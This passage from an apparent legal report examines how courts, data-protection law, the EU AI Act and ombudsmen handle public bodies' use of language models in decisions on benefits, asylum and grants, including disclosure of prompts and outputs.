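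Few applicants could obtain such a comparison, so courts will probably look at working practices. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian ruling on whether decisions were solely automated. The controls that counted against that finding included training advisers to make their own assessments, routinely checking results, keeping records and discussing results with the person concerned. Independent review and a process for moderating decisions also counted. These controls are useful signs of human involvement, but an authority can have all of them on paper while its staff accept nearly every draft.

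A recommendation to refuse is easier to bring within the SCHUFA ruling than a neutral summary, because the recommendation already contains an outcome and the summary does not, however much it influences the official. Outputs such as "account not credible" fall between the two and could decide an asylum claim almost on their own. If a court treated such an output as an automated decision, the authority would need legislation authorising it, even if an official signed the final decision.

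### What an authority must explain under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her finances inadequate. She asked the credit agency for meaningful information about the logic involved.

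The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. It had to be concise and intelligible, so sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. They suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers and decide how much she could see. National law could not replace that weighing with a general rule excluding trade secrets from her right of access.

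A public body cannot meet this standard by asking a language model why it recommended refusal, because the reply may not describe the principles the model applied. It could instead follow the judges' suggestion about different data by running an applicant's file 50 times, then changing her income and running it another 50 times. If the model recommended refusal 45 times on the original file and 6 times on the altered one, she would learn that her income mattered a great deal.

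This method works well for a few facts that the authority already suspects were important. It works less well for a long file, where any of several hundred sentences might have influenced the result. A strict court might also say that the method describes the model's behaviour rather than the principles behind it. But it gives the applicant something she can check and answer, and it doesn't require the supplier to disclose how the model works.

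### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* finished replacing Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

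Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the rules on automated decisions cover a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a demanding interpretation. The reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have authority to change the result before it takes effect. Every decision needs this review, so if she reviews only one draft decision in twenty, the other 95 per cent are solely automated.

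According to the same guidance, a machine that applies a simple rule set by a person is not making its own decision. A language model clearly makes its own decision when it evaluates a file. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will usually fall outside the rules, because it has no significant effect on anyone. That reasoning does not apply to a summary that an official uses in place of the file.

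Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. A public body will usually need either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Disability and asylum files contain a lot of this data, so the reform is less permissive than it looks for some of the highest-stakes decisions.

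Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the public body must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets the duty to give information as a duty to explain the decision in her own case, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. The body should normally respond to a challenge within a month. The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the main decision points. A model that produces a recommendation in a single step has no such points to record, so a department would do better to split the task into separate questions and keep each answer.

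These safeguards apply after the decision. The common law may also entitle the person to answer the case against her beforehand, and the new articles do not remove that right.

Police forces and intelligence services have separate rules. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person promptly reconsiders the decision. A decision by the intelligence services falls outside the rules if the process simply gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

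Article 22D also lets ministers change the scope of the main rules by specifying in regulations, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could confirm the ICO's approach or accept much less human involvement. The ICO's guidance may change too, since *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice.

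### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). It applies when a body bases the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so Article 86 can help someone even when an official used a model but made the final decision.

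Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or help examine asylum and visa applications. It does not list ordinary building permits, and Parona thinks it would not cover the restaurant owner's pandemic bonus either. Article 86 also excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, cases where EU or national law makes an exception, and cases where other EU law already provides the same right. A system that performs only a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people, and an authority might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises interviews.

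The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from that date to 2 December 2027. However, it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter.

The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant would answer that legislators deliberately left Article 86 out of the postponement, and that Annex III already identifies the uses concerned. The authority's argument seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 refers to high-risk systems and not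 simply to the uses in the annex.

Under the amended Article 111(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act generally covers high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office already using a model might therefore claim that it owes no explanation until then.

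Article 26(11) of the Act also requires bodies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. This duty is in one of the postponed sections, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it as having a grace period. Until December 2027, a person may therefore have a right to an explanation of a decision but no right under the Act to be told that a high-risk system was involved.

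### The gap when a human is involved

Huq observes that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced it. Suppose two people apply to their council for help with rent. A model refuses the first application without human involvement, and an official refuses the second after spending fifteen minutes reviewing the file and a draft by the same model. The first applicant can obtain information about the decision, respond to it and ask for a human review. The second gets none of these safeguards, even if the model made the same mistake in both cases.

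There is some logic to this, since the second applicant has already received the human judgement that the first can only request. But he may not know that the official used a model, and so cannot ask what it left out. If he suspects that she barely looked at his file, he must show that her involvement was not meaningful before he can claim the safeguards, and the council holds the information he needs. The ICO says organisations should record how people took part, but an organisation's own description may be unreliable. In recruitment, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers described their software as decision support when the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

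The reform has also changed public bodies' incentives. Shoosmiths points out that the old prohibition gave them a reason to include a human in the process. Where no sensitive data are involved, a council can now fully automate a decision if it provides the safeguards, or involve an official so that it doesn't have to provide them.

General administrative law still covers the second applicant. The official must tell him the gist of any case against him that he could not have anticipated, consider what is relevant and exercise her own discretion. Huq's extended duty to inquire would also require the council to have good grounds for relying on the model. These duties apply however much the model contributed to the council's decision. But the applicant may have to go to court to enforce them, and he must first learn enough to know that he has a claim.

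Some data-protection rights also remain. Shoosmiths explains that a person can object when a public body processes her data for a task in the public interest. The body must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Someone has to consider whether it has such grounds, but may review the general practice rather than the individual decision. The second applicant can also ask for a copy of his personal data and have errors corrected. These rights should cover factual statements about him in a model's summary, but may not cover everything in the draft. In *YS* (2014), the CJEU held that immigration applicants were entitled to the personal data in an official's internal note but not to its legal analysis.

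These rights are of little use to someone who does not think to ask. The council could solve this without a change in the law by stating in each refusal that a model summarised the file and offering to send the applicant the summary.

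## Obtaining evidence of what the model did

A claimant may have a good legal argument about how a model influenced the refusal of her application but be unable to prove the facts behind it. She needs evidence of what the official typed, what the model produced and what the official did with the output, and the public body holds nearly all of it.

### Why judicial review struggles with technical disputes

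English judges ordinarily decide judicial reviews without witnesses or disclosure, because the facts are usually agreed and the argument is about the law. They also rarely admit expert evidence. But whether a prompt pushed a model towards refusal is a technical question of fact.

When the Law Society, which represents solicitors, challenged a cut in criminal legal aid fees in 2018, the court suggested that expert evidence may be relevant if a claimant alleges "a serious technical error" in the reasoning behind a decision. Sales thinks challenges to automated decisions are likely to qualify. He also thinks courts may have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts, which is alien to judicial review, and warns that expert evidence will be slow and expensive. Many people refused a benefit would have to pay an expert more than the benefit is worth.

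### Candour, the administrative record and the court's own inquiries

In England the duty of candour largely replaces disclosure. O'Loughlin's *Government's Duty of Candour* traces its modern form to *Huddleston* (1986), in which a council that had refused a woman a university grant argued that it did not have to help her make her case. The Court of Appeal said that public bodies must conduct judicial review with "all the cards face upwards on the table". The duty now covers facts that would support an argument the claimant has not thought of. If a department's lawyers discover that a caseworker read only a model's summary, they must tell the court even if the claimant complained about something else.

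The duty is to explain the decision, so handing over a "pile of undigested documents" may not satisfy it, as Local Government Lawyer points out. But an explanation without the documents can also mislead. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal said it would have wanted to see the minister's briefing, because an honest witness and a judge may read the same document differently. In an AI case, a witness could truthfully say that a caseworker "used AI to help summarise the file" but omit that the prompt asked for weaknesses in the claim, not realising that this mattered.

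Candour also depends on the public body checking its own conduct. Its lawyers can disclose only what they know, and they may not think to ask whether a caseworker pasted the file into a chatbot.

American courts start with the administrative record, which the agency compiles and judges presume is complete unless the claimant shows otherwise. They allow discovery beyond the record, including questioning officials under oath, only in exceptional cases, usually after a strong showing of bad faith. In the humanities grants case, the record grew from 27 documents to about 3,700 only after the claimants challenged it.

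A prompt and its output should normally be part of the record if the agency considered them. The agency may object that they are internal deliberations, citing *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that privileged deliberative documents are not part of the record. It could argue that a model's draft is deliberative in the same way as a junior colleague's. A claimant could answer that a summary the official relied on for the facts is evidence rather than advice.

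Judges in private lawsuits have treated prompts as evidence. Blakes' *Prompts and Production* reports that a federal court in Connecticut ordered disclosure of every AI prompt an expert witness had used to prepare her report in a case against Shell. She said she had used AI only to narrow down which documents to read. The order is being challenged, and government agencies do not have the same disclosure duties as expert witnesses.

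In civil-law systems, the court can look for the evidence itself. German authorities must give the court their files. If they refuse on grounds of secrecy, a special panel of judges can examine the material privately and decide whether the refusal is lawful. In *Barel* (1954), several candidates told France's Council of State that they had been kept out of the entrance examination for the senior civil service because of their communist views. The Council asked the government for the files and, when it did not receive them, treated the allegation as proved. A judge could respond in the same way to an authority that refused to produce a prompt.

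### The Dutch AERIUS ruling

The most useful ruling on disclosure came from an environmental group's challenge to permits for six Dutch farms. Nitrogen from livestock damages protected heaths and bogs. In 2015 the Dutch government started a programme that predicted a fall in nitrogen pollution and let authorities permit new activity that would use up part of that fall. The authorities had to use a software package called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would add and whether the predicted fall left room for it.

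The Raad van State (Council of State) is the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government. In a later ruling in the case, *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2*, the court recorded that a specialist foundation had produced an expert report on request and that both sides had commented on it. An individual claimant in England would probably have had to find and pay for such an expert herself.

In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State found that AERIUS could be a "black box" for people affected by the permits, even though it was already on a public website with 190 factsheets explaining its results and data. Those people could not check how the authorities had reached a decision, which put them at a disadvantage in court. The ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme fully, in good time, in an accessible form and without waiting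 for a request. Opponents had to be able to examine the material, or have an expert do so, and dispute it with reasons.

For example, the programme assumed that nitrogen pollution would keep falling. But a government research agency had reported that ammonia concentrations in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though estimated emissions had. The provincial authority said the calculations allowed for this, but no document showed how. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten such gaps, including missing calculations behind an exemption for small polluters.

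Benhadi also shows that the court had applied similar reasoning to ordinary modelling software. In a 2015 case about noise from the Groningen ring road, the minister said that the objectors' expert could have made an appointment to see the data. The court held that the minister should have attached the data to the noise report or put them online or, if neither was possible, stated in the report where people could inspect them.

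The 2017 ruling gave the ministers a chance to fill the gaps. In 2019, after putting questions to the EU's Court of Justice, the Council of State rejected the programme for a different reason, that it breached EU nature-conservation law. This did not overturn the disclosure principle, which the Dutch Supreme Court had already applied to automated property valuations for tax in 2018.

### What the same disclosure would mean for a general-purpose model

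People chose AERIUS's assumptions, so the ministers could in principle write them down. A general-purpose model has no such list, but the authority using it still chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided which documents to supply. The data are the applicant's file and anything else the software retrieved. The authority's main assumption is that the model does the task well enough, so the authority should disclose its tests of that model and prompt on that kind of task.

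This would not fully meet the standard in the Groningen case, where the court wanted experts to be able to reproduce the calculation, because experts cannot reliably reproduce a single output from a general-purpose model. The nearest equivalent would be to let the claimant's expert run the authority's own tool, with the same version and instructions, much as the drug company in *Eisai* was entitled to a working copy of the spreadsheet. A strict court might still find the decision impossible to check, but the expert could test the model as thoroughly as the authority could, which would serve the Groningen ruling's aim of letting the parties argue on equal terms.

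The scope of the duty is uncertain. The court said the duty applied "in this case", which concerned a national programme with 4,299 permit applications in its first eighteen months. Benhadi reads the ruling as part of a broader duty to publish the data behind automated decisions. An official who used a chatbot once, to draft a letter, could reasonably argue that her case is very different.

### The records a claimant should request

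A claimant who suspects that a model influenced the decision she is challenging should first ask the public body whether anyone used one, for what purpose and at what stage. If so, records of that use can help her case.

| Record | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether the official asked the right legal question, or asked only for reasons to refuse |
| System instructions, the standing text that a department or supplier adds to every prompt | Whether the department applied an unpublished policy, or told the model to ignore certain circumstances |
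| Model name and version | Whether the department had tested this version, and whether anyone can still run it |
| Settings, such as temperature, web search and memory | How much chance could have affected the output, and whether the model could use material from outside the file |
| Documents supplied, including passages that a search tool retrieved | Whether the important evidence reached the model |
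| Output | What the official had in front of her, which the claimant can compare with the file and the decision letter |
| Edits and approval times | Whether the official changed anything, and how long she had to review it |
| Staff guidance | What the department told officials to check, and whether this official did so |

The applicant should ask for every output, because the official may have run the prompt several times and kept only one result. The records are more useful together. For example, if a summary left out an arrest warrant that she had mentioned at her interview, the documents supplied to the model might show whether the software cut off the transcript before that page or the model received the whole transcript and omitted the warrant. Neither finding would prove that the caseworker failed to read the original transcript, so she would also want any log of the files the caseworker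 opened.

*Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* (Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, 2020) predicted that challenges to automated decisions would rely more on evidence about the system's design. If a department built a tool around a model, this evidence could include pilot results and notes on why the department chose a particular prompt. If an official used a general AI office assistant, there may be no design documents about that use, so the record of the official's session becomes much more important.

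Judges are wary of "fishing expeditions", in which a claimant asks for documents in the hope of finding a case. Searches can also be burdensome. O'Loughlin reports that in one case about child refugees in Calais, a Home Office witness searched his inbox for three words and got 26,000, 30,000 and 43,000 matches. The prompt and output for one application may fill only a few pages, so asking for them is much easier to justify than asking for every email about the department's use of AI.

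### Why running the case again may prove little

If the claimant obtains the prompt and documents, her lawyer may want to run them through the model again. A different result would not show that the original record was wrong, because outputs vary between runs. If a model recommends refusal in 10 per cent of runs, and did so in the claimant's case, there is still a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 reruns will all recommend granting the application.

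That calculation is valid only if the model is the same. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the lawyer can test only a different model, and the results are weak evidence about the original. The supplier may also have changed the model without changing its name, or the department may have revised its system instructions. Even an unchanged model may receive different passages from a search tool if someone has updated the documents the tool searches.

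Reruns are more useful for testing what a particular instruction does. An expert could run the file 50 times with the official's prompt and 50 times with a neutral one. If the model recommended refusal 40 times with the first and 5 times with the second, that would be good evidence that the official's wording affected the recommendation, at least for that version of the model. The department could make the same comparison to show that the wording made no difference.

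Rerunning the model cannot show what the official read or thought. Even if the department reran the case 50 times and the model recommended refusal every time, the department would still have to show that the official had made the decision herself. The original output is therefore usually better evidence than any reconstruction.

### Supplier secrecy and confidentiality rings

Public bodies sometimes refuse to release information because it belongs to a supplier. O'Loughlin cites Hackney Council in London, which would not give details of an algorithm for identifying children at risk because disclosure might harm the contractor's commercial interests. This objection applies to less of the evidence a claimant needs when the tool is a general-purpose model. The supplier may own the model and some of its standing instructions, but the public body holds the prompt, the claimant's documents and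 the output.

English courts have not always accepted confidentiality as a reason to withhold a model. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) argue in *Government Models, Decision-Making, and the Public Law Presumption of Disclosure* that there is now a strong presumption in favour of disclosing models that officials use to make decisions, though they recognise doubts about whether access always helps claimants. In another article, they note that the court in *Eisai* rejected arguments against disclosure based on confidentiality and cost. They also cite *Savva* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal held that a council had to publish and explain its tool for calculating care budgets.

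If material is sensitive, the court can create a confidentiality ring, which limits access to named people who promise not to share or misuse the material. These rings are common in disputes over government contracts, and judges have begun to use them in other public law cases. Some have two tiers, so that lawyers see more than their clients' employees do. In a case about turning back migrant boats in the Channel, the court widened the government's proposed ring to include clients as well as lawyers.

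A confidentiality ring could answer the Home Office's concern that publishing its asylum prompts would create a cyber-security risk, because the claimant's lawyers and expert could examine the prompts without making them public. A ring would be a poor way to handle a summary of the claimant's own interview, because it would exclude the claimant, who is the person most likely to notice what is missing. Rings also lead to disputes over who may see what, and O'Loughlin warns that they restrict open justice. Courts have been unwilling to use them for national security material.

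### Freedom-of-information requests and public registers

A claimant can ask for information before she sues. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public body normally has 20 working days to reply, but it can take longer to consider whether disclosure is in the public interest. If it takes another 20, the claimant has used about eight of the roughly thirteen weeks she has to bring a claim. O'Loughlin points out that a claimant whose request is then refused has less time and still lacks the information.

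The Act can cover prompts. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used it to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. But requests under the Act work best for general material such as staff guidance and test results. For the prompts and outputs in her own case, the claimant should ask for a copy of her personal data. The public body must normally provide this within a month, but it can take up to two months longer if the request is complex.

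Public registers can reveal that a tool exists. Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools. Leslie wants a statute to make compliance compulsory, because people who depend on a public body for benefits or immigration status may be reluctant to take it to court. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the public cannot see the section for systems used in policing, migration and asylum.

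A register entry describes a tool in general, so a claimant cannot learn from it whether her caseworker used the tool or what it produced. An entry is also unlikely to cover an official's use of a general office assistant on her own initiative. It is mainly useful because it gives the claimant a reason to ask whether AI was used in her case.

### Whether public bodies must keep prompts and outputs

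All these routes fail if nobody kept the records, and the general rules do not always require public bodies to keep them. Campaigners relied on the Public Records Act 1958 to challenge UK ministers' use of messaging apps that delete messages automatically. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that the Act requires arrangements for selecting which records to preserve, but does not require public bodies to keep every record until that selection is made. By the same reasoning, a department that deletes prompts after a week might not be breaching the Act.

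The government's guidance to its own lawyers treats anything that records information as a document, so a department's search for a judicial review covers any surviving prompts and outputs. A department that expects a challenge should therefore stop deleting them. This does not help a claimant whose records are already gone, as may happen with a system like Canada's Chinook, whose output the Canadian department deleted every day.

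The US Federal Records Act protects information that an agency keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its decisions. That definition is broad enough to cover a prompt that shaped a decision, but officials may disagree about which prompts did. The EU AI Act is more specific, requiring bodies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but this duty has been postponed until December 2027.

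In *AI Use by Government Must Be Part of the Public Record*, Nault proposes that the Canadian province of Alberta treat prompts, system messages, outputs, model versions and evidence of human review as public records. The best objection is privacy, since a prompt may contain someone's whole medical history. A public body could address this by storing the prompt securely with the rest of the case file and deleting it once the time for appeals and complaints has passed.

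### Candour before the claim, and more time to bring it

Sales suggests that in challenges to automated decisions, the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins. To persuade a judge to give permission, claimants need to know how the system works, so a duty that started only after permission would come too late.

His suggestion is close to what government lawyers already advise. Under their guidance, the duty of candour applies as soon as a department knows that someone is likely to challenge a decision. An official review of judicial review in 2021 doubted this, because the duty is owed to the court and no court is involved at that stage. But in 2022 the High Court endorsed the guidance in a case about the Home Office's seizure of migrants' phones, after the department had seriously breached the duty.

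Early candour can also save money. According to O'Loughlin, the Home Office's early disclosure indicated a substantial risk of race discrimination in its visa-sorting tool. The department then suspended the tool and so avoided a full court case. Departments complain that claimants use letters before a claim to fish for evidence. This is a fair objection to long lists of questions, but a department should be able to say fairly quickly whether it used a model in one person's case.

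Sales also wants courts to be more willing to extend the three-month limit when a claim concerns an automated system. Courts can already extend it, but claimants cannot rely on getting an extension. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe identified the limit as a significant obstacle to gathering evidence (cited in Alshehri, 2025, *Reviewing Grievances of Automated Decisions in UK Administrative Justice*).

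Claimants in other countries often have less time to bring a case, normally one month in Germany and two in France. But they do not need a judge's permission to proceed, and the court can obtain the authority's files after they sue. English claimants have to present an arguable case at the start, so a short time limit harms them more if the evidence is hidden.

The argument against extending the time limit for a challenge is that other people rely on decisions. If a neighbour challenges a building permit a year later, the house may already be built. An extension is easier to justify for someone refused a benefit, especially if the department did not tell her about the model and she acted quickly once she found out.

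### Whether the public body should have to explain the model

A claimant normally has to prove that a decision was unlawful. Sales suggests that if an automated system shows signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces in other cases. The public body has the information, and courts already expect litigants to explain matters that only they know about. He cites a Bahamian case in which an environmental group said it could not afford security for its opponent's legal costs, but lost on that point because it had not said whether its supporters could pay.

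The 22 per cent failure rate in the Home Office's checks of asylum interview summaries might count as such a sign. The department would then have to explain which facts were missing and whether caseworkers noticed. A claimant could not learn this from her own file.

There are serious arguments against shifting the burden. Nobody can fully explain why a general-purpose model produced a particular output. If a public body had to do so, it would lose almost every time, and judges would in effect have banned these models without a decision by Parliament. Departments make millions of decisions, and a few known errors could force them to defend an entire system in each case. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court warned that courts are not well equipped to judge from statistics whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness, a warning Sales himself cites. The duty of candour already requires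 a public body to give an explanation, and judges can draw adverse inferences if it fails to.

Most of these objections are weaker if the public body only has to account for what it did. It could be required to produce the prompt, the output and its test results, and to say what the official checked. It would not have to explain the model's internal calculations, and the claimant would still have to show that the decision was unlawful. If the public body had deleted the records and the court found that unreasonable, the court could infer that they would have helped the claimant.

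## Complaints to an ombudsman

An ombudsman can find out what a model did, free of charge and without the complainant needing a lawyer, but usually cannot order a remedy. If she goes to court instead, she usually has to find this out herself before she can show that it mattered to the decision.

### From complaint to recommendation

Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman a grant for heating costs, and the letter mentions savings she has never had. She suspects that a language model invented them.

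She must first complain to the office and give it a chance to put things right. This is a good time to ask whether anyone used a model, because an evasive answer may become part of the complaint. If the office is part of a UK government department and its response does not satisfy her, she can ask an MP to refer the matter to the Parliamentary Ombudsman (PHSO). She must claim that she personally suffered an injustice.

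The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, accepts complaints directly from any EU citizen or resident and from organisations based in the EU. Complainants need not have been affected by the fault, so campaigners can complain too. In November 2025, RTÉ reported, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that the European Commission had not disclosed its use of generative AI in public documents. One of the documents contained a link generated by ChatGPT. Complainants have two years from learning of the facts to file, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*.

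The ombudsman then has wide discretion over whether to investigate. PHSO will normally decline if the complainant could reasonably have gone to a court or tribunal. If PHSO does investigate, it can read the file, question the caseworker and demand the prompt and output. UK law gives it the High Court's powers to require documents and testimony, so it can see more than a claimant in judicial review normally would.

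Parliament barred PHSO from questioning the merits of a decision that officials took without maladministration, so it cannot criticise the refusal merely because it would have decided differently. Relying on invented savings would almost certainly be maladministration, and PHSO could then recommend an apology, a fresh decision, a payment for the distress and a change in how the office checks its letters.

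Many complaints end before the ombudsman makes a finding. Of the 427 inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed in 2024, the institution complained about settled the matter in 61.1 per cent and the ombudsman found maladministration in 8 per cent, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026). A quick settlement may be all the complainant wants. But if a benefits office refuses her a grant because of savings that an AI tool invented, then pays as soon as the ombudsman calls, nobody finds out how many other letters contain the same error.

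### How ombudsmen's powers differ

| Ombudsman | Making a complaint | Inquiry without a complaint | Obtaining evidence | After finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | Through an MP, generally within one year | No | Same powers as the High Court | Recommends a remedy; can report to Parliament |
| European Ombudsman | Directly, within two years | Yes | Can inspect files and question officials; can report a refusal to the European Parliament | Recommends a remedy; can report to the European Parliament |
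| Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman | Directly; may decline after one year | Yes | Can issue notices that it is a crime to ignore | Recommends a remedy; can report to the prime minister and Parliament |
| Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman | Directly, normally within two years | Yes, including inspections | Entitled to any information needed from authorities | Can reprimand or prosecute officials, or recommend compensation |

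The Finnish ombudsman can prosecute officials, and although it rarely does, this power affects how the office approaches automation. Finland's constitution makes officials personally answerable for their official actions, so an ombudsman who finds a faulty decision has to ask which official made it. In 2019 a deputy ombudsman examined the tax authority's automated assessments after people complained about mistakes in theirs. She found that no statute properly authorised automated assessment, and that it was unclear which official was responsible for an assessment no person had made.

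Parliament responded with general legislation, in force since May 2023. It allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement and people wrote the rules for deciding it in advance, so a language model could not lawfully decide a Finnish benefits claim alone. The deputy ombudsman could not order these changes, and the legislation took more than three years, but it applies to every authority in the country.

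### What maladministration covers

The UK statute does not define maladministration. The minister who took the bill through the House of Commons in 1966 gave examples including bias, neglect, inattention, delay and incompetence. Several common faults in the use of AI fit these examples more easily than they fit a ground of judicial review.

Relying on an untested AI tool can be grounds for a complaint. English courts mostly leave it to the authority to judge how much testing is needed, but an ombudsman can ask whether the testing was good enough. Missing records can also be grounds for a complaint. Deleting prompts may be lawful, but under the published principles of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), public bodies should keep proper records, and a department that cannot explain its own decision has failed to do so.

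Guidance that discourages staff from checking a model's work is harder to challenge in court, because a claimant must show that it affected her own case. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides*, published in December 2024, argues that officials may need more than permission to depart from a system's suggestion. Their employer should train them to find errors, and its procedures should encourage them to disagree. An office that expected staff to approve sixty drafts an hour would fail this standard even if its manual required them to read every one.

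An authority can also be at fault for not telling people that it used a model, even where the law does not require disclosure. The note suggests that the Commission consider telling people when AI has helped to prepare a reply to them, and whether the AI was used for research or drafting.

The same document matches the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems with older principles of good administration. It pairs accurate outputs with the duty to decide on complete and reliable evidence, interpretable outputs with the duty to give reasons, and human oversight with the duty to take responsibility for decisions. The European Ombudsman concluded that the EU's administration must follow these principles whenever it uses AI, even if the Act does not classify the system as high-risk. A complainant can therefore rely on the principles now, before the Act's postponed rules apply.

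The standard is broad but also vague, so two ombudsmen could reasonably disagree about how much testing is enough, and a department may object that it is being criticised for breaking a rule nobody had written down. In the UK, the fault must also have caused an injustice. If a caseworker used an untested model but the applicant was plainly ineligible, PHSO might criticise the department but recommend no remedy for the applicant.

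### Inquiries without a complainant

People rarely complain about software they do not know exists, but most ombudsmen can open an inquiry without a complaint. The Finnish ombudsman, for example, could visit a benefits office, ask for a hundred recent refusals and compare each with the model's output.

PHSO has no such power, although the ombudsmen for Northern Ireland and Wales do. It could not investigate the Home Office's asylum tools just because the department's own checks had poor results. It would need a complaint from someone whose case may have been affected by a tool, and the department does not tell applicants about the tools. PHSO could then look at the tool as well as the individual case, as it has done with other widespread faults.

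### The European Ombudsman and the Commission's AI

In March 2024 Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, asked the European Commission about three AI systems it was planning. The first would summarise public comments on proposed laws, and the second would help staff analyse files in competition cases. The third, called CHAI, would help answer complaints that national governments had broken EU law. Among other things, it would draft replies with generative AI.

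The Commission said its staff would stay in full control of those replies and that it had no duty to consult outsiders about its choice of technology. O'Reilly accepted that these tools would not replace officials but thought they might "semi-automate" decisions by influencing the people who make them. She also doubted that human oversight could ever be complete, because an official who redid all the model's reasoning would not save any time by using it.

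That led her to suggest, more ambitiously, that using a powerful AI system might amount to delegation. EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use they can strictly review against objective criteria, so the Commission could not then leave policy choices to the system. The ruling she relied on concerned an EU financial regulator, so the Commission could reply that using software is not delegation at all.

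O'Reilly closed the initiative on 6 December 2024. She suggested that the Commission should consider a public register of its AI systems, public consultation before powerful new tools are finished, and a voluntary code applying some of the AI Act's requirements to lower-risk systems. She also wanted the Commission's legal checks on new software to cover good administration. These were suggestions, although the European Parliament at one point described them as recommendations, and she made no finding of maladministration. Their main advantage was that they came while all three systems were still in development or procurement, so nobody could yet have challenged a decision made with those systems.

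### The funding bid and the experts' use of AI

A later inquiry arose from an actual decision to refuse a grant. A Polish company had applied to the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, in the round that closed in November 2023. After it was turned down, the company complained that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had left the evaluation to AI. It also feared that they had uploaded confidential business information, and it wanted compensation.

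When EISMEA, the agency that runs the programme, asked the experts, some admitted using AI to edit their reviews and research background information, but said they had not used it for the assessment itself. EISMEA told the company that this had not affected the result.

Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor as European Ombudsman, took up only part of the complaint. In her opening letter of 4 February 2026, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, she declined to investigate the assessment, the confidentiality claim or the request for compensation, because she found EISMEA's explanation clear and reasonable. She opened an inquiry into the rules instead. She asked to inspect EISMEA's correspondence with the experts, and asked whether the experts had to disclose their use of AI and whether the agency ever checked without first receiving a complaint.

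Anjinho closed the inquiry on 3 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, the Commission had recently specified that experts may use outside AI tools only for ancillary tasks and must document that use. She called this an improvement, but thought it "not optimal" that EU bodies would ask for the documentation only after someone complained. She suggested exploring how experts could provide it in advance.

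This result helps future applicants, because an expert who must record her use of AI will find it harder to deny later. The company gained much less. EISMEA's account depended heavily on what the experts said they had done, and the experts had an obvious reason to understate their use of AI. "Ancillary" is also a vague word, since a model that researches a start-up's competitors may influence the score a good deal, even if the expert chooses the number herself.

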